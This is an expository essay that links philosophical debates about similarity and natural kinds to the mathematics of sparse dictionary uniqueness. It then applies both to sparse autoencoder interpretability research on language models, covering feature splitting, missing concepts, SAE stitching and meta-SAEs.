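Blumson prefers to keep every property and weight each one. He gives each property a "peculiarity" between 0 and 1, and its weight is 1 minus its peculiarity. If two predicates exclude each other, the peculiarity of their disjunction must be at least the sum of theirs. It can be greater, so that "yellow or purple" can be more peculiar than "red or orange" even when the single colours match in peculiarity. These rules give "red and square" at least as much weight as "red", and "red or square" at most as much. This is sensible for judging resemblance, since red squares are more alike than red things in general. But it doesn't help decide whether "red" or "red square" is the more basic unit, because the rules never give a conjunction less weight than its parts.

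The rules also don't specify where the weights come from. Goodman would take them from what matters to a person at the time, and Lewis from degrees of naturalness. Quantities raise another problem, which Blumson admits he has not solved. A two-kilogram object is more like a three-kilogram one than like a ten-kilogram one, so a property such as "between one and four kilograms" must have some weight. But for every r between three and four, "between one and r kilograms" must have at least as much weight as that property. The two lighter objects share infinitely many such properties, so the total weight of their shared properties is infinite.

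Resemblance nominalists hold that two things are both red because they resemble each other and other red things, so resemblance does not depend on anyone first listing their properties. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra, who defends this view, replies to Watanabe that the theorem needs negative, disjunctive and conjunctive properties, and that genuine resemblance does not involve them. He has to assume that degrees of resemblance are basic facts, fixed independently of us. He also has to distinguish properties that always occur together, the most extreme form of the companionship difficulty. If the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, resemblance among actual animals cannot separate the two properties. Rodriguez-Pereyra therefore appeals to merely possible animals that have one organ without the other, which commits him to their existence as well.

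### Goodman's strictures

Goodman doubted that any fixed weighting of properties would work. At an airport, a pilot cares about a suitcase's weight and a passenger about its owner and destination, while a bystander may notice its colour. Which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The first two look most alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of dye, so to someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more alike.

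Of the seven strictures, two concern pictures and metaphor and another restates the problem of imperfect communities. The remaining four bear directly on concepts.

The first of these four objections is that resemblance doesn't determine which marks count as the letter a. A small "a" can look more like a small "d" than like a capital "A". Goodman could find no suitable respect in which all a's are similar except being a's, and to say that all a's are alike in being a's is only to say that all a's are a's. Similarity also doesn't determine whether two events are runs of the same experiment. Two runs always differ in some ways, and we need at least part of a theory to tell whether the differences make the second run a different experiment.

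Similarity does not guide prediction either. Suppose we have measured the pressure of a gas at several volumes and want to predict the next value. We expect it to be like the earlier ones, but any value will lie on some curve that passes through them. "The future will be like the past" is therefore true whatever happens, so it gives no basis for choosing one value over another. Goodman suspects that we count things as similar because our practice of prediction has led us to group them together, rather than the reverse.

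The last and most general stricture is against defining similarity by shared properties. Any two things are similar if sharing one property is enough, and no two things are similar if they must share all of them. Counting shared properties gives every pair the same score, as in the ugly duckling theorem, and weighting them by importance makes the score change with the context.

Similarity depends on context, but that alone is not a decisive objection, since motion is relative too. A statement that something moves is complete once we add a frame of reference. Goodman argues that when we complete a statement of similarity, the word "similar" becomes redundant. If we say that two things are similar in both being red, we have only said that both are red. A person who defines red by similarity would therefore need the concept red to say which similarity they meant.

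This argument is weaker when the respect is a dimension, such as hue, than when it is a particular property, such as red. A red thing and an orange one are close in hue without sharing a colour. Goodman considers this case and asks whether middle C is more like the D next to it, which is nearer in frequency, or the C an octave higher. He allows that laboratory methods, if they agree, can give a standard measure of similarity within one kind of quality. But he thinks that such results create a measure instead of discovering one, and that they cannot be combined into a constant measure of similarity between whole objects.

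Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman as claiming only that the most general thing we can say about kinds is that some are relevant for some purposes. On this reading, a fact about nature, such as one about the stars or the nucleus of an atom, may well make a kind relevant. Goodman therefore need not hold that all groupings are equally good, though he still denies that one set of kinds is correct for every purpose.

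### Quine on similarity and kinds

Quine came to similarity through another of Goodman's puzzles. Call an object *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect an emerald first examined after that date to be green. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) gives the intuitive answer that green emeralds form a kind because they are similar to each other in a way that grue ones need not be. But Quine could not find a satisfactory definition of similarity or of kind. Watanabe thought this puzzle and his own had the same root, and in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) he proved a general theorem that covers both.

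We could define two things as similar if they belong to the same kind, and measure how similar they are by counting the kinds they share. But if every set is a kind, the count is the same for every pair, so we need to say which sets are kinds. Saying that the members of a kind share a property does not help, because Quine finds properties no clearer than kinds.

The reverse definition, of kinds by similarity, fails too. Suppose a kind is a set whose members are all more similar to one another than they all are to anything outside it. Quine considers the set of things that are at least two of red, round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of these properties, and perhaps nothing outside the set is as similar to all of them. The set would then be a kind, even though it includes red rubber balls and yellow croquet balls but not yellow rubber balls. This is another imperfect community,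 so comparative similarity does not remove the problem.

Quine answers that we are born with a standard of similarity. A child rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. A standard like this must exist before any learning, because learning requires treating a new stimulus as more like some earlier ones than others. Quine supposes that natural selection shaped this standard, since creatures whose groupings led to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing.

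For this to explain our success at prediction, the innate spacing has to match the world's regularities, but only well enough for survival. Colour is prominent in human perception but has little place in fundamental physics. Quine describes how people revise their standards of similarity as they grow up and again as science develops. In chemistry, we can compare substances by how many of their molecules match in composition and structure, without a general notion of similarity. Quine regards this as a sign that a science is mature. So he accepts innate similarity as the starting point for concept learning, but not as the final standard for which concepts are right.

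### How people compare things

Psychologists often represented items as points in a space, with more similar items closer together. Distance is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot describe people's judgments if they consider a more similar to b than b is to a. Amos Tversky (1977) tested this in *Features of Similarity*. He asked 69 people to choose between two phrasings for each pair of countries, such as "North Korea is similar to Red China" and "Red China is similar to North Korea". Sixty-six chose the first. In a further test, people rated the similarity of the same pairs on a numerical scale. Half saw each pair in one order and half in the other. On average, the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

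Tversky explained the asymmetry by comparing sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

where f measures how salient a set of features is and θ, α and β are weights. The first term counts what the two share, and the other two subtract what only a or only b has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a has three features and b has ten, that they share two, and that every feature counts equally. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of a to b is 2 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, whereas that of b to a is 2 − 4 − 0.1 = −2.1. People pay more attention to the distinctive features of the first item, so a comparison that starts from the richer one comes out lower.

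Tversky also varied the alternatives people could choose from. He asked one group which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland for a second group, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent Hungary. People could readily divide the countries by political system when the list included both Poland and Hungary, but geography was the easier division when it included both Sweden and Norway. The facts about Austria, Sweden and Hungary were the same for both groups, so a single fixed list of similarities cannot reproduce both sets of choices.

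These results support Goodman on context, but they also show that the variation follows rules. However, Tversky's formula does not say where the features come from, so the investigator has to supply them. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985) made this point in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, a review and argument rather than an experiment. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on forever, and we know to ignore such shared features only because of background knowledge. In their view, a concept holds together because its members fit into a theory that explains them. For example, we may conclude that a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed is drunk because drunkenness would explain the behaviour, even though we are unlikely to have stored jumping into pools in clothes as a feature of "drunk".

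Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner (1993) gave a different answer in *Respects for Similarity*. They agreed with Goodman that things are similar only in particular respects, but argued that the act of comparing them helps determine which respects count. In one experiment, people listed what two drawn shapes had in common. One shape was ambiguous and could be seen as having three or four prongs. People tended to say it had three when it was paired with a three-pronged shape, and four when it was paired with a four-pronged one.

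This makes the respects in which two items are similar less arbitrary than Goodman suggested, because the items themselves constrain which features a person finds. But it is a problem for a method like Carnap's, which gives each item a single set of quasi-components. If an item's features depend partly on what it is compared with, there may be no such set.

### Conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors, whose account of natural properties Leitgeb used to repair Carnap's construction, agrees that counting shared properties cannot define similarity. He starts from dimensions such as hue, size and temperature, and measures similarity by distance:

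d(x, y) = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)²)

The weights w₁ to wₙ set how much each dimension matters in the present context, and they can account for Goodman's glasses. Let the two dimensions be colour and acidity, with water at (0, 0), acid at (0, 1) and dyed water at (1, 0). Water is then at distance √w₂ from the acid and √w₁ from the dyed water. Changing the weights changes these distances without moving the liquids. Water is closer to the acid if colour matters more, and closer to the dyed water if acidity matters more, as it does to someone about to drink.

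A natural property is a convex region in a space of this kind. One way to get convex regions is to choose a typical example of each property and assign every point to the nearest example. With fixed weights, the points closer to one example than to another all lie on one side of a straight boundary. Each region is the overlap of such sides, so it is convex. A child who has seen one typical red and one typical orange can therefore classify shades nobody has named for them.

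The approach's convexity test can also exclude grue, but only if we may assume that hue is the right dimension. Suppose one axis is hue, with green at 0 and blue at 1, and the other is time. Grue things are green before the changeover date and blue after it. The point halfway between a green one day before the date and a blue one day after it is a blue-green on the date itself. That point is not grue, so the region for grue is not convex. But if we replace hue with a coordinate that is the same before the date and runs in the opposite direction after it, grue has the value 0 throughout and forms a convex region, while the region for green is no longer convex.

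Gärdenfors takes some dimensions from perception and allows that people learn others. His account resembles Quine's innate spacing but adds an explicit geometry and a rule for drawing boundaries. In *Similarity After Goodman* (2011), Lieven Decock and Igor Douven use this account and Tversky's to argue that Goodman's criticisms contain real insights but do not justify abandoning similarity. Their conclusion is reasonable for a psychologist, who can measure how people space colours and how the weights change. It doesn't help anyone derive the dimensions from similarity, because distance in a conceptual space is defined only once the dimensions and their weights are set.

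## When mathematics guarantees a unique sparse dictionary (from 2003)

Distances between points cannot determine which axes to use, because rotating the axes leaves every distance unchanged. Linear factor models have the same weakness. Such a model writes each data vector h as Dz, where the columns of D are the factors and z lists how much of each factor the vector contains. For any invertible matrix R,

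h = Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

so the factors in DR fit the data exactly as well as those in D. Rotations are the familiar case. A linear autoencoder with no sparsity requirement is a model of this kind. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, note that minimising its reconstruction error fixes the subspace that the atoms span, but leaves the atoms themselves free up to an invertible transformation.

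Sparsity can single out one dictionary when several fit the data equally well. Suppose every data point in a plane lies on the horizontal or vertical axis. The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) then represent each point with a single atom. If we rotate both atoms by 45 degrees, every point except the origin needs two. So if we allow only one atom per point, the two original directions are the only ones that work.

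In these theorems, "unique" means unique up to order and scale. We can always list the atoms in a different order, or double an atom and halve its weight, without changing the reconstruction.

### Codes for a known dictionary

Even with a known dictionary, a vector can have more than one code. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the length of GPT-2's activation vectors, h = Dz is a system of 768 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, looked for the sparsest one. They defined the *spark* of a dictionary as the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals zero with weights that are not all zero.

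If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different codes with at most k atoms each. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a proof that takes only three lines:

1. Suppose Dz = Dz′, where z and z′ each have at most k non-zero entries.
2. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries.
3. If z and z′ were different, at most 2k atoms would be linearly dependent, which contradicts a spark greater than 2k.

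The condition is also necessary if weights can be negative. When 2k or fewer atoms have a weighted sum of zero, we can move half the terms to the other side of the equation and get two codes for the same vector. The red, blue and purple atoms in the earlier example have a spark of 3, so only one-atom codes are guaranteed to be unique. The reddish purple at (2, 1) had two codes with two atoms each.

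Positive weights can make codes unique even where the spark condition fails. The red, green and blue arrows at 120 degrees also have a spark of 3, yet mixtures of at most two of them never coincided, because their only dependence, up to scale, is red + green + blue = 0. Two different positive codes for the same point therefore differ by the same amount in all three colours, so one of them must use all three. Ordinary SAEs use only positive weights, so the spark condition is sometimes stricter than necessary for them.

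In d dimensions, the spark can be at most d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors are dependent. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a dictionary with independent random entries from a Gaussian distribution reaches this maximum with probability one. In 768 dimensions, such a dictionary has a spark of 769, so every code with up to 384 atoms is unique. But the spark of a particular dictionary is hard to compute. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, point out that even checking the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

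### Mutual coherence

The *mutual coherence* μ of a dictionary is a cruder quantity but much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, so it is 0 if all the atoms are at right angles to each other and 1 if two of them lie on the same line.

Low coherence implies a high spark. Suppose that p atoms of length one have a weighted sum of zero, and let c be the weight of largest absolute value. If we take the inner product of the sum with the atom that has this weight, that atom contributes c. The other p − 1 atoms together contribute at most (p − 1)μ|c|. They have to cancel c, so (p − 1)μ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes with at most k atoms are unique if

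k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Researchers first noticed this kind of uniqueness in signals built from spikes and sinusoids, according to Bruckstein and colleagues. For a signal of 100 samples, the dictionary contains 100 spikes, each confined to one sample, and 100 sinusoids, each spread over the whole signal. Its coherence is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the general bound guarantees uniqueness for codes with up to five atoms. A sharper bound for dictionaries made of two sets of perpendicular atoms extends the guarantee to nine. Uniqueness can fail at ten, because ten evenly spaced spikes add up to the same signal as ten suitably chosen sinusoids.

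Geometry limits how low coherence can be, since more than d atoms cannot all be at right angles in d dimensions. For m atoms, the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the coherence μ is at least about 0.0325, so it can guarantee unique codes only up to k = 15. SAEs often use more than 15 atoms per activation. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 80 on Gemma-2 2B, a language model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. The lowest possible coherence for that shape is about 0.0138, which guarantees unique codes only up to k = 36, so no training procedure could bring these SAEs within the guarantee.

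The dictionary's codes may still be unique, because the coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries in 2,304 dimensions would have unique codes for k far above 80, though that guarantee assumes perfect reconstruction.

### Approximate reconstruction

A high spark helps little when the reconstruction contains errors. For example, if 180 atoms lie in a plane, spaced one degree apart over a half circle, no two are parallel, so the spark is 3 and one-atom codes are unique. But the atom at 31 degrees can reconstruct a point in the direction of the atom at 30 degrees with an error of less than two per cent of the point's length. An SAE allowed that much error could use either atom.

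We therefore need to know how close small groups of atoms come to being dependent. The *restricted isometry property* measures this. A dictionary has the property at level δ, between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most a given number of non-zero entries. In other words, a sparse code and the vector it produces have nearly the same length, so a small group of atoms cannot almost cancel out.

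To compare two codes with k atoms each, we need the property for 2k atoms. Suppose both codes reconstruct h to within ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, which gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ)

In the half-circle example, δ is the cosine of one degree, about 0.99985. The codes can therefore differ by up to 162 times the reconstruction error.

Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that recovery is stable when the dictionary has favourable structure and the codes are sufficiently sparse. Bruckstein and colleagues' version of the bound replaces 1 − δ with 1 − μ(2k − 1). With the lowest possible coherence μ for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the difference between the codes is at most 3.2 times the reconstruction error for k = 10 and 8.4 times for k = 15. From k = 16 onwards, 1 − μ(2k − 1) is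 negative and the bound no longer applies.

Random dictionaries do better than coherence suggests. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, cite results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. For many kinds of random dictionary, a constant C times the earlier figure of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough for accurate recovery. With 4,096 atoms and k = 80, k log(m/k) is about 315, so 2,304 dimensions would be enough if C is no more than about 7. But SAE training does not choose atoms at random, and verifying restricted isometry for a learned dictionary would mean checking every combination of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore check a weaker version that covers only combinations occurring in the data.

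### Learning the dictionary from data

In SAE training, both the atoms and the codes are unknown, but the data can still determine the atoms. Suppose there are three atoms at right angles in three-dimensional space, and each data point combines two of them. The points then lie in three planes, one for each pair of atoms. With enough points in each plane, we can identify the planes, and the three lines where they intersect give the directions of the atoms.

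Suppose that the second and third atoms never occur together. The data then fill only two planes, which intersect along the first atom. We can replace the second atom with the sum of the first and second, adjust the weights, and still reconstruct every point with two atoms. (If weights must be positive, this works only for points with at least as much of the first atom as of the second.) More points in the same two planes would not help. The uniqueness theorems therefore require *richness*, meaning enough different combinations of atoms and enough varied samples of each combination.

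Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a theorem of this kind in 2006. As Hillar and Sommer describe it, the dictionary must meet the spark condition, and every sample must use exactly k atoms. Every possible set of k atoms must have at least k + 1 samples. Any k + 1 samples from the same set must span k dimensions, and any k + 1 samples from different sets must span k + 1 dimensions. The dictionary is then unique up to the order and scale of its atoms, but only among dictionaries that meet the same conditions, and a learning algorithm might return one that does not.

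Hillar and Sommer removed this restriction. Their theorem rules out every alternative dictionary that has the same number of atoms and uses at most k of them per sample. For k = 1, the proof considers one sample for each of the m original atoms. The alternative dictionary must represent each sample as a multiple of one of its atoms. It cannot use the same atom for two samples, because the two original atoms would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. Its m atoms therefore match the original m one to one.

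For larger k, Hillar and Sommer start by matching whole sets of k atoms. The samples from one set span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough samples, at least k of them must use the same set of atoms in the rival dictionary, because it has only finitely many such sets. The two sets then span the same subspace. Once every original set is matched, intersecting the subspaces gives matches between sets of k − 1 atoms, then k − 2, and eventually single atoms, much as intersecting planes gave lines.

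The number of samples in these theorems depends on C, the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. Song and colleagues used 16 directions with three active at a time in their artificial data, so C would be 560.

| Theorem | Sufficient number of samples | For 16 atoms and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues, with conditions on the rival | (k + 1)C | 2,240 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random samples for a given dictionary | (k + 1)C | 2,240 |
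| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes that works for every dictionary meeting the spark condition | kC² | 940,800 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, one set of codes as above, with noise allowed | m(k − 1)C + m | 17,936 |

These numbers are manageable for a toy problem, but not for an SAE. With 4,096 atoms and k = 80, (k + 1)C is more than 10¹⁷¹. The theorems show only that this many samples are enough, and Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with fewer. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) needed only on the order of d log d random sparse samples, but only for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions.

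Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that applied sparse coding to 16-by-16-pixel image patches after a random matrix had compressed them to half as many numbers. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the striped, edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. The learning algorithm had found essentially the same codes without access to the pixels, so meaningless-looking atoms alone are not a good reason to reject a dictionary.

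### Noise, fewer combinations and the wrong size

Garfinkle and Hillar wanted to explain why different sparse coding algorithms find similar patterns in different collections of natural images. Real data contain noise, so they asked whether dictionaries that fit almost equally well must also be close to one another. They proved that if the error is small enough, each recovered atom differs from the true one by at most a constant times the error. The constant depends on the true dictionary and the codes, and is generally infeasible to compute.

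They also showed that the data need not contain every combination. A smaller set is enough if every atom occurs in the same number of combinations and is the only atom common to all the combinations in which it occurs. For example, if we arrange 4,096 atoms in a 64-by-64 grid and use each row and each column as a combination, each atom is the only one that its row and column share, so 128 combinations are enough. The spark condition can also be relaxed to require only that the atoms in any two of the combinations that occur, taken together, are independent.

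For the grid, the theorem still requires more than 10¹⁴⁰ samples per combination, because a rival dictionary could spread those samples over a huge number of its own combinations. In simulations with small examples, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the required number almost always sufficed, but they leave open how many samples are necessary.

The theorem also covers dictionaries that are somewhat too large. If each atom occurs in r combinations and the learned dictionary has e more atoms than the true one, then at least m − (r − 1)e of the m true atoms appear in it, up to the usual error, as long as e is small enough. In the grid, r is 2, so a dictionary with 100 extra atoms still contains at least 3,996 of the 4,096 true ones. A dictionary with fewer atoms than the true one cannot fit the data within the permitted error. The size still needs an upper limit, to exclude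 the dictionary with one atom per sample.

Garfinkle and Hillar describe uniqueness as typical. If the atoms and weights come from continuous probability distributions, and there are enough samples and dimensions, the dictionary is unique and stable with probability one. A dictionary that contains red, blue and their exact sum is an exception of probability zero, but a network could well learn concept directions related in this way. The constant in the error bound is also finite with probability one, but it may be large.

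### Finding the unique answer

A unique solution can still be hard to find. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, even when the dictionary is known. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has almost 10¹⁶ possible sets of five atoms to check.

Two faster methods work if the code is sparse enough. Orthogonal matching pursuit starts with no atoms and adds the one that most reduces the remaining error. It then recomputes the weights of all the chosen atoms and repeats both steps until the error is small enough. Basis pursuit finds the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which is a standard linear programming problem. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that both methods find the sparsest code if k is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2, the same bound that guarantees uniqueness. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this guarantee also extends to k = 15 at most.

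Learning the dictionary along with the codes is harder. Many algorithms alternate between computing codes for the current atoms and adjusting the atoms to fit those codes. Hillar and Sommer note that proving that such methods converge can be difficult. Their theorem applies only once an algorithm has reconstructed the data.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that SAE training can miss a better solution. They drew 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions and generated 100,000 samples with five atoms each. Such a dictionary has a spark of 81 with probability one, so five-atom codes are unique. When the learned atoms were matched to the true ones as well as possible, an ordinary SAE had an average cosine of only 0.48, while a variant that learns its latents in a fixed order reached 0.81. The variant's reconstruction error was also much lower, 0.007 against 0.026, so the ordinary SAE had stopped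 well short of the best available fit. The theorems do not strictly cover this experiment, since they assume (k + 1)C samples, which would be about 450 million here. But a shortage of data cannot explain the difference between two methods trained on the same kind of data.

### Assumptions that a trained SAE may break

An SAE trained on a language model can fall outside these theorems in at least five ways:

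- Its reconstruction is not exact. According to Wang and colleagues, Song and colleagues showed that a TopK SAE with exactly k active latents and zero error would satisfy the spark condition. Real SAEs have errors, and nobody knows whether these are below the threshold in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem.

- The experimenter has to guess k and the dictionary size. If k is too small, the true dictionary itself cannot reconstruct every vector. If it is too large, rivals may fit as well: in a plane, any two atoms that are not parallel can represent every point once k is 2. Peng and colleagues observe that earlier uniqueness results hold both numbers fixed, and their own theorem lets them vary.

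- Atoms may not be well separated. Because ordinary SAEs use only positive weights, they need two atoms to represent a direction and its opposite. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such nearly opposite pairs. These bring the coherence close to 1, and the coherence guarantee then covers only codes with a single atom.

- The data may lack the necessary combinations. If every text about tennis is also about sport, the combinations that contain "tennis" always have "sport" in common too, which violates Garfinkle and Hillar's condition. We could then add the sport direction to the tennis atom and reduce the weight on sport to compensate.

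- The encoder may not find the right code. The theorems concern the best possible sparse codes, which are hard to compute with so simple an encoder. Nelson and colleagues point to work by Gregor and LeCun (2010), who needed a specialised recurrent network to predict good sparse codes for a known dictionary, even with correct codes as training examples. In an SAE, the atoms adapt to whatever codes the encoder produces, so a weak encoder can also lead to the wrong dictionary.

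## Dictionary size: whether larger sparse autoencoders split, miss or merge concepts (from 2023)

The uniqueness theorems apply to dictionaries whose size is right or nearly right. Nobody knows the right size for a language model, or whether there is one, so researchers have trained SAEs of many sizes on the same network and compared the results. If larger SAEs only add concepts that smaller ones missed, a large enough SAE might find them all. But if larger SAEs also split or merge the smaller ones' concepts, the list of concepts depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

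### The idea of true features

Much of the early confidence in SAEs came from work on a very small network. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They looked most closely at an SAE with 4,096 latents.

One member of the team scored how well interpretations fitted a sample of 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. He saw inputs from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by the inputs that activate them most. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a larger automated test, the language model Claude used descriptions of latents and neurons to predict which next tokens each made more likely. It was right 74 per cent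 of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

They then trained a second network on the same text from a different random start, and trained an SAE on it. For each latent in the first SAE, they found the latent in the second whose activity correlated most closely with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. A latent for Arabic script had a match with a correlation of 0.91. This was the main evidence that what SAEs find is not just an accident of one training run, although half the latents had a best match below 0.72. The team suggested that the networks might really differ, or that the two SAEs might divide the same concepts differently.

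They had already seen such divisions within one network. An SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mostly for letters in base64, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. The team called this *feature splitting*.

They proposed that the network has an ideal set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited size would find. Similar features have similar directions, so an SAE with too few latents uses one latent for a whole cluster of them. On this view, a small SAE summarizes the true features and a larger one adds detail, so choosing exactly the right size matters less.

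Some of their own results fit this picture badly. Latents from a smaller SAE sometimes merged in a larger one instead of dividing neatly like the branches of a tree. One large SAE had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Perhaps the network represents "the" and "physics" separately, and the SAE combines them because one active latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two. Or perhaps the network itself has a direction for "the" in physics, which could give more specific predictions than adding its predictions for "the" to those for physics. Bricken and colleagues thought the second explanation was probably true to some extent.

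### Concepts missing from a very large dictionary

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the same company trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million latents in use.

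"Scaling Monosemanticity" also found splitting. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes, with nothing similar nearby in the smallest, so increasing the size seemed to add new concepts as well as split old ones.

Even the largest SAE lacked latents for some concepts that Sonnet knew. To look for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short phrase naming it and took the five most active latents on the last token. A person then judged whether any of the five latents' descriptions specifically mentioned the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the SAE had latents for only about 60 per cent of them.

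Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often its name occurred in the training text. Chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a 50% chance of having one at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, which is a little less than once in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The team thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and that finding them would take more computing power than was used to train Sonnet.

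A borough without its own latent may still be in the dictionary in another form. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The search therefore counts concepts that lack a dedicated latent, which is not the same as information that the SAE has lost. The dependence on frequency also makes it harder to read the dictionary as a list of the network's own units. An element doesn't become less of a unit because people write about it less often. (It remains unclear whether the SAE's training text or Sonnet's is responsible, because the two were very similar.)

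### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues wanted to determine whether larger SAEs capture new information or divide the same information more finely. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent, so their method, SAE stitching, can insert a latent from one SAE directly into another.

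1. Add one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and measure the error over many inputs.
2. If the error falls, the latent supplies something that the smaller SAE lacked, so it is a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had this content and the sum now includes it twice, so it is a *reconstruction latent*.
3. Testing every combination would take too long, so use a shortcut. Find the atom in the smaller SAE that has the highest cosine with the new latent's atom. Treat the latent as novel if that cosine is below a threshold.
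4. Add all the novel latents. Then link each reconstruction latent to every atom in the smaller SAE whose cosine with it is above the threshold, and swap each linked group for its counterpart in the larger SAE.

These steps gradually turn the smaller SAE into the larger one. The second-smallest SAE for GPT-2 has 1,536 latents, of which 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The larger SAE's error is 18 per cent lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half the improvement.

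Differences between training runs cannot explain a share of 43 per cent, because only 6 per cent of latents lacked a counterpart in another SAE of equal size. However, the number of novel latents depends on the cosine similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after seeing which latents reduced the error. A cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66 degrees, so two latents counted as counterparts in Gemma can point in very different directions. The fall in error is better evidence that smaller SAEs are incomplete, and they saw it at each increase in size from 768 to 12,288 latents.

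The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. They also improved reconstruction on average, although a typical swap made it slightly worse, so presumably a few swaps brought large improvements. Some latents in the larger SAEs had high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller one. Splitting alone would not produce this pattern. The larger SAEs seemed to have merged concepts, as "blue" and "square" can merge into "blue square".

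### Meta-SAEs

To look for merged concepts directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 atoms of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE rebuilds each atom as a weighted sum of, on average, about four of its own 2,304 directions.

One of the 49,152 latents responds to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt its atom from six meta-latents, described roughly as science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It broke a rugby latent down into meta-latents for sports activities, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and sports leagues.

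To test whether such lists were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each direction in the meta-SAE with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse.

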